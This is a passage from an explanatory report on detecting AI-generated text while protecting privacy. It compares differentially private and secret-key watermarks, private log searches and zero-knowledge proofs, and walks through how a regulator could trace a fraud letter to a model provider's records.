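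One letter's colour is therefore weak evidence. If the regulator starts with even odds that a letter came from the model, a green result raises the probability to only 59% at ε = 1 and 64% at ε = 2. A letter that did not come from the model has a 50% chance of being green.

The formal guarantee is local differential privacy. "Local" means that the protection is already in each text before anyone collects it. For every key and every possible text y,

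e^(−ε) × p(y) ≤ p_marked(y) ≤ e^ε × p(y)

where p(y) is the probability that the model would write y without the watermark, and p_marked(y) is the probability with it. Even someone who has the key can't use one text to shift the odds between the marked and unmarked model by more than a factor of 2.7 at ε = 1, or 7.4 at ε = 2.

Across many letters, the small excess of green adds up. The method adapts a survey technique from 1965 called randomised response, in which people answer a sensitive question partly at random, so that no single answer gives anyone away. The researcher then corrects the total for the known amount of randomness:

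estimated share from the model = (share that is green − 0.5) / (m − 0.5)

where m is the green share among marked texts, 0.731 at ε = 1. If 1,139 of the 2,000 letters are green, the green share is 0.5695, and the estimate is 0.0695 / 0.231, or about 30%. The regulator learns that roughly 600 letters came from the model, but not which ones.

Han and Hashimoto tested this on mixtures of 2,000 passages of web text, using four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The middle 90% of estimates extended about 7 percentage points to either side at ε = 1, and 4 points at ε = 2. The average estimate was off by less than 0.4 points at both levels, so most of the error was random and would shrink with a larger sample.

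In a harder test with 100 essays that all answered the same question, the typical (root-mean-square) error was about 11 points at ε = 2. Estimates for code were less accurate, because when a model repeats a solution, that solution gets the same colour each time. Making more than half of all possible responses green reduces this bias, but the estimate then needs more texts.

The method works poorly when few of the texts come from the model. If the true share is 2%, an error of 7 percentage points makes the estimate useless. Even under ideal conditions, the regulator would need about 127,000 letters at ε = 1 to get within 1 point of the true share 90% of the time.

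Editing is a bigger problem for letters. Changing one character changes the hash, so an edited letter is as likely to be red as green and looks like text from elsewhere. If senders had edited half of the 600 letters, even just to add a name, the estimate would fall to about 15%. Most people edit letters for reasons other than disguise, so they would still do so even if, as Han and Hashimoto hope, a watermark that can't expose individuals gives people less reason to disguise their text.

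The protection also weakens when one person uses the model repeatedly, because the ε values add up. The watermark therefore protects someone who sends one complaint much better than someone who posts every day under the same name.

At ε = 1, the model has to generate about 1.5 responses for each one it sends, rising to about 2 at ε = 2. This is far more extra work than SynthID-Text requires, which is less than 1%. A provider could reduce the extra work by colouring only the first 50 tokens, as the web-text experiment did, and discarding only rejected openings.

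A provider in the EU probably couldn't use this watermark alone, because the Act requires the provider's outputs to be detectable as AI-generated. If the provider also added an ordinary watermark, anyone with access to the ordinary detector could again test each letter individually. For now, a regulator that needs a count will have to use the ordinary detector, and should discard the individual results once it has the total.

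### The methods compared

The table compares methods for investigating a single text. The log figures are for the example provider's 3 × 10^10 records and the letter's 20 fingerprints. The private watermark test is VOW, in which the provider applies its key to a text it can't see.

| Method | Privacy leakage | False attribution | Cost | Usefulness to oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private set membership | Provider learns nothing about the letter if the asker holds a full copy of the codes; asker can still test guesses | Standard wording, quotations and planted records can match | 600 multiplications per letter; a 10 TB download, then 320 GB a day | Finds recent text that someone copied or lightly edited |
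| PIR with keyed codes | Provider learns nothing about the letter; asker can still test guesses | Same as private set membership | 19,200 core-seconds and about 2.8 GB of traffic per letter, plus 68 GB of hints and daily updates | Same searches, for askers who can't hold a full copy |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Hide the key, model weights or prompt; provider usually sees the text | Expose a false calculation, but not misreading or forgery | 30 to 175 s for a watermark test on 2,000 tokens; at least 41 times the original computation to prove that a model produced a text | Strong evidence for a court or for checking a provider |
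| Secret-key watermark | Needs no logs; provider sees the text | Testers can measure chance errors; translation, proofreading and forgery can mislead | Under 1% more time to generate text with SynthID-Text | Available now and works after logs expire; weak on short or paraphrased text |
| Private watermark test | Provider sees the approximate length and the account asking; asker sees each token's colour | Six errors in a million unmarked texts; detector feedback helps forgers | 62 ms per 500-token test; generating text takes up to 2.4 times as long | Gives evidence others can check; no provider offers it |

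Zero-knowledge proofs can be used alongside the other methods. An oversight body should ask for one when the provider has a strong interest in the result, as in a lawsuit against it.

For an ordinary inquiry, the secret-key watermark is the practical choice, mainly because it already exists. Its main weakness is that the provider reads the letter. The Code encourages providers to use privacy-preserving technology where feasible, and to accept a derivative of the text that doesn't reveal its meaning. VOW's blinded token pairs seem to fit that description, so a regulator that wants confidential tests could press providers for a version of VOW that works with their own watermarks.

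Private searches of logs are harder to justify as a routine service, because they require a large archive and let the people searching test guesses about other users. They make more sense as a restricted second step for serious cases.

### The regulator's letter from start to finish

Suppose the fraudster generated his letter on 3 November and sent it unchanged. The regulator received a copy on 16 November. The provider keeps records for 30 days, so the stored response will expire on 3 December. The regulator doesn't know when he generated the letter, but it can assume that it has little time to act.

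Before running any test, the regulator should ask whether it matters if a model wrote the letter. Fraud is illegal either way, and the bank account named in the letter may lead to the fraudster sooner. If the test result wouldn't change what the regulator does next, it shouldn't run the test.

If the answer does matter, the regulator records the question, the exact text, the date the letter first appeared, the false positive rate it will accept and the providers it will ask. Recording these first prevents the regulator from trying different excerpts or thresholds until one gives the answer it wants.

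Before submitting the letter for the watermark test, the regulator replaces the victim's name and address with other words. The Code requires detectors to tolerate small changes that people make for privacy, such as blurring a face in a photograph. With SynthID-Text, changing a two-token name affects the scores of at most six tokens. If the name appears three times, the letter loses at most 18 of its 300 token scores.

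It then sends the redacted letter to each provider on its list and downloads the signed results. It keeps both versions of the letter, because the hash in a signed result will match only the redacted one.

A negative result should usually end the inquiry into that provider. At the detection rates Rijo reports for OpenAI's watermark, a negative result lowers the chance that the text came from the model from 50% to 17% if nobody edited the text, but only to 46% if someone changed a quarter of the words. That remaining uncertainty doesn't justify searching users' conversations, so the regulator should continue only if other evidence points to that provider, such as a screenshot from the fraudster's phone.

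A positive result may also be enough if the regulator only wants to warn the public that fraudsters are using AI to write such letters. It can then report that the letter carries the provider's watermark and stop. It should continue only if it needs to trace this particular fraudster and has no less intrusive way to do so.

In a **narrow log lookup**, the regulator searches one provider's records for a single week, chosen from the letter's postmark. It uses an oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF), so the provider can't see the letter. Each day has its own key, so checking the letter's 20 fingerprints takes 140 multiplications for seven days, instead of 600 for 30 days.

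The regulator sets its rule in advance, such as requiring at least eight of the 20 fingerprints to match the same record. It also asks whether the record is older than the letter's first known appearance. The answer should not include the account name, the prompt or any other part of the conversation.

The regulator should stop if nothing matches. The record may have expired, or the user may have turned logging off, but searching more weeks or more companies would expose more people on weaker grounds. The regulator should also stop if the only match dates from after the victim received the letter, since that record may be the victim's own.

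If an earlier record matches, the regulator has to stop it from expiring, but without learning whose it is. In the fingerprint design described earlier, a match gives the regulator a record number. If the law allows, the regulator can send that number to the provider and ask it to preserve the record. The provider then learns which response is under investigation, but its staff don't need to open the record, and every other record expires on schedule.

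Until a provider offers a private lookup, the regulator would have to ask a court to order the provider's staff to run the search, and the staff would then see the letter. The order can still limit the search to one week and require software to compare the texts, so staff open a record only if it passes the agreed threshold.

The regulator now asks a judge to order disclosure of the account behind the preserved record. It should provide the signed watermark result, the number of matching fingerprints, the dates, the error rates and the number of records searched. It should also say what else it has tried and mention innocent explanations, such as a user having asked the model to translate someone else's letter.

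The order should cover the account details for one record. If the judge also needs to know whether the model wrote the letter or only corrected it, a second order can cover the prompt for that response. Neither order requires disclosing the rest of the user's conversations.

If the account belongs to a company that built an app on the provider's model, the provider may know only the company, and the regulator would need a separate order to identify the company's customer. If the account belongs to someone who had reported the scam, the regulator should close this line of inquiry and delete the details.

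Otherwise, the regulator has a suspect but not yet proof of fraud. Someone else may have used the account, or its owner may have written a sample letter that the fraudster copied. Payment records or the device used to send the letter could show who committed the fraud.

Most others who request verification should stop much earlier. A school can discuss a positive watermark result with the student and look at her drafts, so it doesn't need to search a provider's logs. A newsroom with a leaked memo should never ask which account generated it, because the answer might expose its source.
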